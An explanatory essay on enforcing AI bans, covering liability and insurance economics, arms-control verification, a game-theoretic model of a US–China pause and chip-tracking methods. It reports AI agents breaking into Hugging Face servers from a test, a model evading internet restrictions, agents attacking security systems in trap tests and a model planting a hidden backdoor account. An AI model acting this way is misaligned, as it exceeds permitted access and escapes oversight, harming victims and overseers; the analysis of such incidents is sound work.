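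Drivers who received the larger fine did reoffend less, by about 15% over the next six months, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after a year. Kaila's explanation is that drivers misjudge how fines rise with speed and learn only when they are fined. In Germany, where fines are stable and don't depend on income, other researchers found that drivers do stay below the thresholds.

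Large companies employ lawyers to read the rules, so they should know them better than a speeding driver does and may respond more to the severity of the penalty. However, the penalty may not fall on the person who made the decision. A manager who gets a bonus for launching a product early may have left by the time the company is fined, and the shareholders then pay.

Studies of companies are less conclusive than studies of street crime. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 106 studies. New or changed laws had a small deterrent effect on companies, while regulatory policies such as inspections had mixed effects on companies and a modest but consistent effect on individuals. The results for punitive sanctions were too mixed to support a conclusion. The evidence was of low quality, and older studies found effects more often, possibly because their designs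 were weaker.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 80 results from 58 studies. Among measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and not in every type of study. Combinations of measures deterred both companies and individuals more consistently. Regular inspections with some education or cooperation seemed promising.

Street policing may be a poor guide to corporate offenses, as an older case in Nagin's review suggests. After German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply, but fraud changed less. Fraud depends less on whether a police officer is nearby, and most corporate breaches of an AI ban would be more like fraud than robbery. Better detection would probably deter AI companies, but nobody yet knows by how much.

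### Liability or rules in advance

Late enforcement includes fines and liability, which is a legal duty to pay for the harm one has caused. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four factors that determine whether liability or safety regulation controls a risk better. The table shows how each factor can favor one or the other.

| Factor | Favors liability when | Favors rules in advance when |
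|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The firm understands the risk and the possible precautions better than a regulator does | The regulator knows as much or more |
| Ability to pay | The firm can pay for all the harm it might cause | The harm could exceed what the firm owns |
| Chance of escaping suit | Victims can tell who harmed them | Harm is thinly spread, appears late or has no obvious cause |
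| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so courts hear few cases | A cheap check prevents many expensive cases |

Developers usually know more about their own models than regulators do, which favors liability, but they don't always know enough. In 2026, Anthropic and its contractor wrongly believed that certain test machines were offline. A government tester that examines several companies' models may also notice patterns that no single developer sees.

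Several of the year's incidents also show how a developer could avoid being sued. The organizations that hadn't noticed Anthropic's intrusions couldn't have sued until the company told them, and a victim that does notice an intrusion may not know whose model was responsible. A court could correct for this by raising the damages. If victims sue in only one case in four, quadrupling the damages restores the expected penalty, provided the firm can pay.

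Administrative cost depends on what the ban covers. Checking every small AI application in advance would take a large staff. But few companies train the most capable models, so testing those models may cost less than dealing with one major accident.

A government can use both regulation and liability. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that neither is always better, because regulators lack information and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay for the harm. Using the two together is therefore generally better than relying on either alone.

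### A firm worth less than the harm

Inability to pay limits deterrence even if everyone knows who caused the harm and the courts work perfectly. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that a person with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 accident liability the same as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have.

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing €50 billion of harm, which is an expected harm of €500 million. A developer worth €5 billion can lose at most €5 billion, so its own expected loss is only €50 million. It might then build the system to earn €100 million, even though the expected harm is five times as large.

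The developer will also spend too little on safety. A precaution that halves the risk would save society €250 million on average. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, this precaution would save the developer only €25 million. If the precaution costs €40 million, the developer won't take it.

The outcome can differ under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it failed to take proper care. If the court counts the precaution as proper care, taking it frees the developer from liability and saves it the full €50 million, so spending €40 million makes sense. Shavell finds that, as a result, fewer poor injurers are careless under negligence than under strict liability. But the same developer still wouldn't spend €100 million on a precaution worth €250 million to society. Courts must also decide what proper care is, which is difficult when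 the precautions for advanced AI are still changing.

The same limit undermines Becker's proposal to compensate for rare detection with enormous fines. If regulators catch one breach in a hundred, even a fine that takes everything a €5 billion company has deters only breaches that would gain it less than €50 million. A fine larger than the company could pay would deter no more, so only better detection or a check before the harm could strengthen the deterrent.

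### Whom a penalty can move

A developer responds to the threat of a penalty mainly by taking more care, for example by isolating its tests, monitoring its agents or delaying a release. Liability for a break-in can encourage these precautions even if nobody at the company wants one.

A customer who plans to misuse a system may also hesitate if the police can identify and reach them. The threat of punishment is a weak restraint on someone working for a foreign government, like the operators of the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, because they may have almost no chance of being punished. It is also weak against an attacker who expects to die, since punishment may not matter to them. A provider can still stop such people by blocking their accounts, whether or not they fear a penalty.

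The Hugging Face break-in is different because agents carried it out and no person chose the attack. A fine on OpenAI would not have taken anything from the agents. The threat of one could only have influenced people's earlier decisions about how to train the model, isolate the test and respond to alerts. Even a very careful company might still suffer a break-in that no penalty could have prevented. Punishment after the harm can therefore make breaches of a behavior ban less common, but it can't be relied on to stop any particular one.

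### The case for acting late

Enforcement after harm reduces the risk of false alarms, because a court can judge what happened, while a regulator acting in advance must predict it. It also requires less foresight from lawmakers. They don't have to list every dangerous ability or choose the right test score, because a general duty to pay for harm covers accidents that nobody anticipated.

Liability also leaves the choice of precaution to the developer. One company might prevent break-ins by removing its agents' internet access, and another might find it cheaper to check each action before it takes effect. A rule requiring one method could burden a company for which the other works better.

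Harmless uses benefit most when punishment comes only after harm. A security consultant who scans a client's network with permission never has to prove anything to a regulator, and an adult who edits their own photograph causes no harm that anyone could sue over. The penalty applies to people who cause damage, but fear of it may still lead developers to refuse some lawful requests.

These advantages are strongest where harm is moderate and repeated, because victims can receive compensation and companies can learn from earlier cases. One example is an AI office assistant guessing a colleague's password. They are weaker when a company couldn't pay for the harm, or when the [first harm might leave nobody able to impose a penalty].

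### Insurance paid before the harm

Minimum-asset rules and compulsory insurance are both meant to make injurers face the full cost of the harm they cause. Shavell (2005) notes that such requirements exist for driving, hazardous waste, construction and banking. If a party's assets at least equal the harm it might cause, it has the right incentives when deciding how much care to take and whether to engage in the activity.

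Few developers would buy enough insurance voluntarily. In the earlier example, a fair premium for €50 billion of cover would be €500 million. Nine tenths of that would cover losses that a company worth €5 billion could never pay itself. In Shavell's 1986 model, an injurer who is indifferent to risk would buy no cover in this situation, and even a cautious one with few assets might buy none.

Compulsory insurance would change the developer's calculation before any harm occurred. The developer would have to pay a €500 million premium, so it would no longer build a system that earns €100 million. If the insurer could verify a precaution that halves the risk, it could cut the premium by €250 million, and the developer would spend €40 million on that precaution. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer before any harm, even though liability arises only afterwards.

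How insurance affects a developer's care depends on what the insurer can observe. In Shavell's example of a nuclear plant, an insurer that can't tell how well the owner trains its operators gives the owner less reason to train them. An AI insurer could check whether a test machine is connected to the internet, but would find it much harder to tell how an agent will behave on untried tasks. If the premium doesn't depend on what the developer does, insurance can make the developer less careful than it would be without cover.

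Insurers must also be able to pay. If they would sell only €10 billion of cover, the premium would not reflect four fifths of the harm in the example. Requiring cover for the full amount would then effectively ban the activity, and a high requirement could also exclude small developers whose systems are safe.

### Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed another solution in his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. It addresses uninsurable risks, meaning possible disasters so large that no insurer or court could fully compensate the victims. Courts would award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's own loss, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that came close to such a disaster or arose from the same danger. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still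 had the money and the courts still existed.

The developer worth €5 billion in the earlier example expects to pay only €50 million of the €500 million in expected harm its system creates, which leaves a gap of €450 million. If the same weakness also has a 10% chance of causing a €20 million accident, a court could close the gap by adding €4.5 billion in punitive damages to the compensation for that accident, since 10% of €4.5 billion is €450 million. The developer could just afford to pay. If the chance were only 5%, the punitive damages would have to be €9 billion, more than the developer could pay. The proposal therefore works best when dangerous systems cause smaller accidents fairly often before they cause a disaster.

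The Hugging Face attack might qualify. Its direct damage was limited, but it revealed a failure to contain agents, and the same failure could matter far more with a stronger model. A court would still have to estimate how likely the larger disaster was, and the doubts Koessler and her coauthors raise about such estimates apply here too. An estimate of 0.1% instead of 1% would cut the award by about nine tenths.

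Developers might also prevent the small accidents without making a disaster less likely, for example by blocking their agents from known websites. Weil would therefore give more weight to accidents whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk. This weighting improves the incentive but gives the court another difficult question to settle.

American law would make such awards hard to obtain. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil wants them available without it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court also indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. The award in the example is 225 times the compensation, so a legislature might have to create a separate penalty.

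Very large awards could also discourage companies from looking for their own breaches. Suppose a developer reviews its own records, as Anthropic did in 2026, and finds an accident that would cost it €4.52 billion in court but that outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering. The expected cost of keeping quiet is €452 million, so a developer that cares only about money will report the accident only if reporting costs less. A court could offer a 90% discount for reporting, but that would also remove about nine tenths of the award's intended deterrence. Independent monitors and better records on victims' computers would raise the chance of discovery, so a smaller discount could encourage reporting.

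## How early must a state learn of a rival's breach?

A court can fine a company that breaks an AI ban, but it can do little to a powerful state. If a government violates an international agreement, the other parties therefore have to respond themselves, and they must learn of the breach while a response can still help. How long they have depends on how quickly the violator can turn the breach into a lasting advantage. Nuclear inspectors have used numerical estimates of that time since the late 1970s. In a model from November 2026, an economist attempts something similar for AI, though most of the inputs are invented for illustration.

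### Why detection alone doesn't deter

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* called "After Detection—What?". Arms control experts were then arguing mostly about how to detect violations such as secret nuclear tests, and Iklé thought they were neglecting what would happen next. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a 1960 memorandum for the research institute RAND, he had already argued that the risk of detection won't deter a government unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains.

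Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, reviews the consequences Iklé considered. Iklé expected little from world opinion because the public forgets quickly. He thought economic and political sanctions would worry cautious governments more than adventurous ones. The injured country might also drop its sanctions to protect other policies it cared about more. He doubted sanctions would work without military measures behind them.

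Iklé divided the military measures into two kinds. Restorative measures return the injured country to the position it would have held without the agreement. For example, if one side secretly tests nuclear weapons, the other resumes its own tests. Iklé thought this threat was weak, because a country that cheats gains an advantage if it escapes detection and is no worse off than before the treaty if it is caught.

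Punitive measures go further. The injured country concludes that its rival is hostile and builds up its forces until the rival is worse off than if it had never cheated. This is a stronger threat, but carrying it out means spending more on defense and risking a faster arms race. The threat works only if the rival believes the injured country would accept both.

In an agreement to pause AI development, restarting one's own research would be a restorative measure. How well the threat of a restart deters a violator depends on how much the violator values the pause. It does not deter a government that sees the pause only as an obstacle, because that government loses nothing when the pause ends. But a government that fears a catastrophe in an unrestrained race would lose the safety the pause provided, so it has a reason to comply even if the other side threatens nothing worse.

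### How nuclear inspectors define "timely"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert material from civilian nuclear programs to weapons. Its safeguards are meant to detect a diversion in time, and it uses two measures to define "in time."

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one nuclear explosive. Conversion time is how long the country would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a weapon. The agency uses conversion times to decide how often to inspect. The table also lists the agency's detection goals for different materials. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes these goals from an older edition of the agency's glossary.

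| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or chemical compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

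The conversion times rest on pessimistic assumptions. The IAEA assumes that the country has all the workshops it needs, has practiced with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the weapon. Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, found the shortest estimate of 7–10 days reasonable. He calculated that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

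Cochran objected to the one-month goal, however. With inspections 30 days apart, a country that diverted plutonium metal the day after one could finish making weapon parts about three weeks before the next. A shorter interval wouldn't fully solve the problem. He argued that ten days, or even a month, leaves too little time for diplomatic pressure. The parts would be ready before the agency's staff could finish their report to its governing board, let alone before the board could take the matter to the UN Security Council.

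The goals therefore match the speed of the materials in the lower half of the table much better than that of pure plutonium. Cochran noted that inspections were also less frequent than the goals required, because of limited money and resistance from member countries.

A country could also steal plutonium slowly enough that inspectors could not distinguish the loss from measurement error. Cochran gave the example of a small plant that extracts plutonium from 80 tonnes of used fuel a year. The fuel contains about 1% plutonium, or 800 kg. The plant's accounts are typically uncertain by 0.5% to 1%, which is 4 to 8 kg. A country could remove up to a bomb's worth over the year within that margin. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, so a country could remove the same amount from one of them in about a month.

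### What corresponds to conversion time in AI?

For a secret training run, the closest equivalent is the time from the start of the run to a model that gives its owner an important advantage. As in the nuclear case, this depends on the starting material. A government with only chips and data must train a model from the beginning, while one that already has a capable model may need only a little extra training to remove its refusals. Inspections frequent enough to catch the first government in time could come too late to catch the second.

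A monthly inspection might be too slow even for a training run that starts from scratch. A run on the 10,000 chips in the earlier example would pass the EU's compute threshold in about 29 days, so one that began just after an inspection might finish before the next. But passing that threshold doesn't by itself give a country a decisive advantage, and a frontier run would take much longer with so few chips.

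A forbidden act by an agent leaves far less time to respond. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents lasted three days. No government could learn of such an act by a rival laboratory's agents, consult its allies and respond before it was over. The agents' operator, or software that blocks their actions, would have to stop it. Other states could respond only to a pattern of such acts, or to a government that refused to restrain its developers.

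How early a state must detect a breach varies most for bans on uses of AI. In the 2025 espionage campaign, an attack on a single organization probably took only hours. A state that secretly handed nuclear launch authority to an AI system might gain nothing from it until a crisis years later, so a rival that discovered the change after 12 months could still press it to reverse the change. These differences make a single detection deadline for all AI bans impractical. The IAEA's separate detection goals for different nuclear materials are a better precedent.

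Cochran could use a figure from 1945 to check an estimate still in use in 2005 because shaping metal takes about as long as it used to. AI training, by contrast, gets faster as countries install more chips, so a detection deadline that is adequate when governments sign an agreement may be too late two years afterwards.

### A model of a pause between two rivals

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turns this problem into a calculation. Gan considers two countries that agree to stop making their AI more capable while they continue safety research. The leader is six months ahead. The other country might attempt a breakout, a secret violation meant to win a decisive advantage before its rival can respond.

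In the model, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, twice as long as its original lag. The follower does its own research and also borrows knowledge the leader has already developed. This borrowing closes about 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first. Catching up takes so long because the borrowing slows as the gap narrows, so the follower has to close the rest of the gap mainly through its own research.

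The response window, w, is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own program after learning of the breach. In Gan's main example, the restart time is zero, so w is 12 months.

Whether the follower attempts a breakout depends on what it expects to gain. Gan gives each country the same four payoffs.

| Outcome for a country | Symbol | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival doesn't respond in time | T | 3.2 |
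| Both countries keep to the pause | C | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | R | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | S | 0.6 |

These numbers combine the risk of a catastrophe, the value of surviving, the value of controlling advanced AI and the cost of developing it. For example, Gan values survival at 1 and full control at 4, and assumes the two countries share control equally if both pause or both race, so each country's share is worth 2. If both pause, the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the cost is 0.2, so C is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 40% and the cost is 0.8, so R is 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8, or 1.0.

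Monitoring produces findings at random, at an average rate of m per month. The chance that a breakout lasting w months produces no finding is e^(−mw). If there is a finding, the leader restarts and both countries race, so the follower gets R. If there isn't, the follower gets T. It has no reason to break out as long as

(1 − e^(−mw)) × R + e^(−mw) × T ≤ C

Rearranging gives e^(−mw) ≤ (C − R)/(T − R). Taking logarithms gives the monitoring rate needed for deterrence:

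m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln((T − R)/(C − R))

With Gan's payoffs, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. Dividing ξ by the 12-month window gives m = 0.032 per month, or about one finding every 31 months. At that rate, the chance of detecting a breakout within the window is only 32%.

Such weak monitoring can deter because the follower would lose more from a failed breakout than it would gain from a successful one. It gains 0.7 if it succeeds (3.2 instead of 2.5) and loses 1.5 if the leader finds out in time (1.0 instead of 2.5). At a 32% chance of detection, the expected gain and loss are equal. But a government that tried anyway, perhaps because it valued control more highly than Gan supposes, would succeed 68% of the time, so preventing most breakouts would take far more monitoring than deterring them does.

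The leader in Gan's model responds with what Iklé called a restorative measure. This deters cheating because both countries prefer the pause to the race, so a cheat is worse off, not "even", when the pause ends. A punitive response would reduce the monitoring needed. If it left the follower with a payoff of 0.5 instead of 1.0, a 26% chance of detection would be enough, but only if the follower believed that the leader would carry out a punishment that also hurt the leader.

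### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's model, the two countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. Research speed doubles only when computing power quadruples, so a research program started a year later runs twice as fast.

The gap in capability stays the same during the pause because neither country is advancing. But a breakout that begins later starts with more chips and closes the gap sooner. The required monitoring rises as the window shrinks, and Gan assumes that each unit of monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 units.

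| Months since the pause began | Window in months | Findings per month needed | Payoff from the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0 to each country, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. That buys at most 0.056 findings per month, which is enough to deter a breakout only if the window is at least 6.89 months. The window falls below that length at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would cost both countries more than the pause is worth to them.

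A fixed detection deadline can fail even sooner. Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to discover a breach within ten months. That would leave the leader two months to spare if the breach began at the start of the pause, but if it began a year later, the follower would already have overtaken the leader by the time anyone noticed.

Gan applies the result to Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race. They would then pause development from 2035 to 2040. This five-year pause would be more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in the main example, so it would need cheaper monitoring, a larger benefit from cooperating or some way to slow the growth of computing power.

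### How far to trust the 18.9 months

The exact date deserves little confidence. Gan's study is a single-author working paper, and Gan used an AI model to help derive and check the algebra and to write the code. Gan also acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a long way.

| Assumption changed | Last month in which both countries would still support the pause |
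|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supported |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and borrows nothing | Never supported |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader during the pause | 25.5 |

The risks matter as much as the costs. In Gan's main example, a race has a 40% chance of catastrophe, but the underlying model of AI development gives 80% for a race that begins at once and 2.3% for a three-year pause. With those figures, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart the race, even after discovering a breakout. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the leader's threat to restart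 becomes believable from month 6.1. The shrinking window then ends support for the pause at month 10.4.

Lower risks cause the opposite problem. In a version where unrestrained development by one country carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the leader would readily restart, but the pause is worth so little that support for it lasts only until month 0.1. This kind of agreement works only if a race is dangerous enough that countries want to avoid it, but safe enough that a threat to resume it is credible.

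Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is a decisive success. In the main example, though, the leader would still build AI that surpasses human experts first, even if it paused for the full three years while the follower advanced. A breakout would benefit the follower only if it could use its temporary lead for something important before the leader built that AI, such as an attack on the leader's military networks.

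The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than the date, because it holds in every version of the model that starts with a window. However, it depends on the follower having more chips to use in secret each month, which a good agreement would try to prevent.

### How much computing power a violator could hide

Gan's follower runs its entire normal research program in secret. Plan A would make that difficult. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and training would take place only in the audited centers. A violator would have to rely on chips it had kept out of the count.

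Gan gives a formula for how long a follower takes to catch up if it relies only on its own research. For a follower that starts six months behind, the formula gives these catch-up times with different amounts of hidden computing power.

| Hidden computing power, as a share of what the leader uses for research at full speed | Catch-up time at the start of the pause | Catch-up time two years later |
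|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.4 months | 1.2 months |
| 25% | 8.0 months | 2.4 months |
| 10% | 11.3 months | 3.6 months |
| 1% | 23.7 months | 9.5 months |

Inspectors who found most of the hidden chips would gain less time than one might expect. Reducing the hidden share from 25% to 1% only triples the catch-up time at the start. Even a violator with 1% could catch up in less than ten months if it waited two years and its secret stock kept growing as fast as the leader's.

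Stopping that growth would help a great deal because new chips would no longer shrink the window. If a violator with 10% could add no chips after the pause began, it would need about 16 months to catch up, whether it started at once or two years later. Better training methods could still shorten the window, and a country could study those methods with few chips.

Counting errors limit how far inspectors can shrink the share of computing that a state could hide, as they do for plutonium. If inspectors could account for only 99% of the work done by 100,000 chips, the remaining 1% would equal the output of 1,000 chips, enough to pass the EU's threshold in about 290 days. Detection would depend on whether inspectors could add up small discrepancies at many sites over many months.

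One disadvantage of a hidden data center, compared with a hidden enrichment plant, is that it uses more power. Cochran quotes an estimate by the proliferation specialist Marvin Miller that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year might draw less than 100 kilowatts and cover about 500 square meters. If each AI chip and its cooling needed one kilowatt, 1,000 chips would draw ten times that. This is still modest for an industrial building, so satellite pictures of cooling equipment or records of electricity use might not reveal such a site.

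### How soon each check would give a signal

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors can follow the chips from the factory. A search could also miss a training run split among many small sites, none of which would look suspicious from outside.

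Tracking chips can also give earlier warning than most other methods, which detect the secret run itself. Chips have to leave the factory or a declared site before such a run can begin, so a missing shipment can be noticed before the catch-up time starts. The table compares the main methods described by Scher and Thiergart and by Baker and colleagues. The timings are inferences from how each method works, since many of the devices don't exist yet.

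| Method | What would raise the alarm | Likely time of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras at declared sites | Chips are missing | At once if someone is watching, otherwise at the next visit |
| Chips that report their location | A chip moves or stops answering | At the next location check |
| Activity logs kept by the chips | The work differs from what the country declared | During the run, if analysts read the logs promptly |
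| Devices that read the traffic between chips | The work differs from what the country declared | During the run, if the analysis is continuous |
| Power meters, combined with repeating some of the declared work | The chips did more than the country declared | After inspectors have repeated the work and added up the totals |
| Interviews with staff | Answers conflict | At the next round of interviews |
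| Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies | Someone reports or discovers the plan | At any time from the planning stage, or never |

The technical methods that would detect a breach fastest are the furthest from being ready. Baker and his coauthors expect a determined state could get around the chip-based and device-based checks until researchers solve a long list of problems. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one design, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and compares the chip's memory with the declared work. They think engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

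Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology, so an agreement signed soon would depend heavily on them. Even infrequent reports could meet Gan's requirement for deterrence. If 100 people know about a secret program and each has a 0.5% chance per year of reporting it, the rate is 0.042 reports per month, above the 0.032 needed at the start of the pause. With only 20 people, the rate would be 0.008, which is much too low. A government would also choose loyal staff and threaten their families, so the true chance per person might be far below 0.5%. Baker's group likewise says that how well these programs work depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

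These methods also fail in different circumstances. Logs and traffic readers cover only chips that inspectors know about. An insider might reveal a hidden site but miss a forbidden run disguised as ordinary work at a declared one. Using several methods together would raise the overall detection rate and make it harder to defeat them all with one trick.

One of Scher and Thiergart's proposals would slow the violator down instead of speeding up detection. Inspectors would let chips exchange data quickly within groups of, say, 128, but only slowly with anything outside their group. Each group could still answer users' text requests, but the groups couldn't work together efficiently on a large training run. A violator would first have to remove the restriction, which would take time and might alert inspectors. Low-enriched uranium gives inspectors extra time in the same way, because a country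 has to enrich it further before using it in a weapon.

### Disputed evidence

Gan assumes that every finding is true and visible to everyone, but real findings may be false, and some parties may not be able to see them. An unexpected rise in a data center's power use could come from a secret training run, a faulty meter or a lawful job that somebody forgot to declare. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell from power consumption alone what chips are doing when a state is trying to hide it.

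Iklé believed that democracies would act on evidence only if the public saw it as authoritative and impartial. Roberts writes that American evidence often failed that test. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxic weapons, known as "Yellow Rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It didn't persuade America's allies, and many of them came to distrust later American claims. The Clinton administration had similar trouble defending its bombing of a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. Roberts adds that other governments may find it easier to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing the violator.

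Even a well-founded accusation can take years to settle. NIPP's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* includes the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk among its four historical cases of violation. The United States discovered the radar by satellite in 1983, during its construction. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space and didn't admit until 1989 that the radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The delay did little harm, because a radar of that size takes years to build and this one never entered service.

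An AI pause would leave much less time for argument. In Gan's main example, the window must be at least 6.89 months, and at the start of the pause the follower would need 12 months to catch up, so the leader has at most 5.1 months to confirm and debate the evidence and restart its program. The official inquiry into the Khan Shaykhun attack took more than six months. On Gan's numbers, an inquiry that long into a suspected training run would make the agreement unworkable from the start.

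### When a government doesn't respond

A government may accept the evidence and still do nothing. Under Gan's formula, a leader that acts on only half of its findings needs twice as many to deter the follower. At the start of the pause, the two countries are willing to pay for about 1.7 times as many findings as deterrence requires. So if the follower expects the leader to act on fewer than about 57% of its findings, the pause has no support even at the start. More sensors wouldn't help, because neither country would pay for them.

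The injured country has reasons to hesitate. Restarting AI research brings back the danger that led it to agree to the pause, and the country may hope that a quiet protest will be enough. It may also need the violator's cooperation on trade or a war elsewhere, the kind of competing interest Iklé had in mind.

In agreements with many members, states that do not feel threatened by a breach may also leave enforcement to those that do. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in making North Korea comply with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while East Asian countries showed little interest in Iraq. A secret AI program might threaten more countries at once than a few North Korean bombs, but governments without advanced AI would have no program to restart and could contribute only sanctions or political pressure.

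Such pressure has had some effect. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to move North Korea toward a nuclear agreement in the 1990s. The agreement later collapsed, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so the pressure delayed the program but did not end it. In an AI pause, a few extra years could be valuable if the parties used them for safety research, but a violator that needs only months to catch up could finish before sanctions had much effect.

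Governments can shorten the argument by agreeing in advance which discrepancies would trigger an inspection within days and which would let the other side restart its program. Gan suggests tightening the detection deadline as the pause goes on, or scheduling the restart for a date before the window becomes too short. Baker and his colleagues point out that a treaty can make refusing to cooperate with inspectors itself a violation. The other parties could then respond to the refusal without having to prove that a secret training run was under way.

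## What can still be undone when a breach is found?

The value of discovering a breach depends on what someone can still undo at that point. A government that discovers a rival's secret training run in its second week can demand that the rival stop it. A year later, training may be over and the finished model may be running in several places.

Reversing a breach means ending what the ban forbids, for example by deleting a model that has a banned ability. Repairing the harm means restoring what the victims lost or paying them for it. Doing one does not accomplish the other. If OpenAI deleted every model that took part in the Hugging Face attack, Hugging Face would still have to make 41 servers safe again. Rebuilding the servers alone would not stop the same models from attacking somebody else.

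A breach can become irreversible before it is found, even when it is found early. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights on Monday, thousands of people download them, and on Tuesday a tester finds that the model has a banned ability. The developer already cannot take that ability out of circulation. Finding it on Tuesday rather than a year later still gives possible victims an extra year to prepare, which may reduce the harm.

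### From a stopped run to a death

| What has happened | What someone can still do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A training run is under way | The developer can stop it | Saved checkpoints, and what the staff have learned |
| One developer holds a finished model | It can delete the weights | The data, code and chips to train the model again |
| Customers use the model on the developer's servers | It can withdraw access | Answers and software that customers already have |
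| A model acts in a forbidden way | The developer can restrict or retrain it | The acts it has already carried out |
| Someone has stolen or published the weights | Very little, once copies spread | Every copy outside the developer's control |
| Other developers know the method | Nothing | The knowledge |
| An attack has damaged a computer system | The owner can rebuild it | Stolen data, and losses during the outage |
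| Someone has died | Nothing | The death, for which a court can only award money |

Even stopping a run can take longer than it should. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that OpenAI's staff had to shut one down by hand in September, about two and a half hours after monitors caught a model evading its internet restrictions. The company now claims it can halt such a job within 35 seconds of an instruction.

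Deleting a model works only if the developer knows where every copy is. The developer can still train a similar model afterward, so a regulator who orders a deletion also has to forbid training a similar one.

Withdrawing a model or its products stops new uses but doesn't undo earlier ones. For example, Mythos 5's malicious software had already run on 15 systems by the time the package registry removed it.

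Retraining is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's earlier tests had missed. Because OpenAI still controlled the model, it was able to pause access, turn the failures into new tests, improve the model's training and add monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

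OpenAI also tested Astra on traps modeled on the Hugging Face attack, in which an agent given a very hard task could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. The company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. But in AISI's simulation, a pre-release version of Astra completed unrequested supply-chain attacks more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests differ, and AISI may have had an earlier version of Astra than OpenAI tested. Still, the results suggest that a developer can train away a known fault while a related one remains.

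Once the weights are public, the developer loses these options. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason in July 2025 when he indefinitely postponed the company's open-weight model to run more safety tests. A court can order websites to remove the files, but it can't find every copy on a private disk.

Knowledge of a method can spread even without the model's weights. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without publishing the training method in detail. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a comparable model, R1, and described how it was trained. Even if either model had then been deleted, other developers would still have known that the approach worked.

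Repairing a damaged system depends on finding all the damage. In the espionage campaign of 2025, Claude created a hidden account that the attackers could use to return. An owner who restored the database but missed that account would have left them a way in. Data theft is even harder to undo, because the victim has to trust that whoever took the data has deleted every copy.

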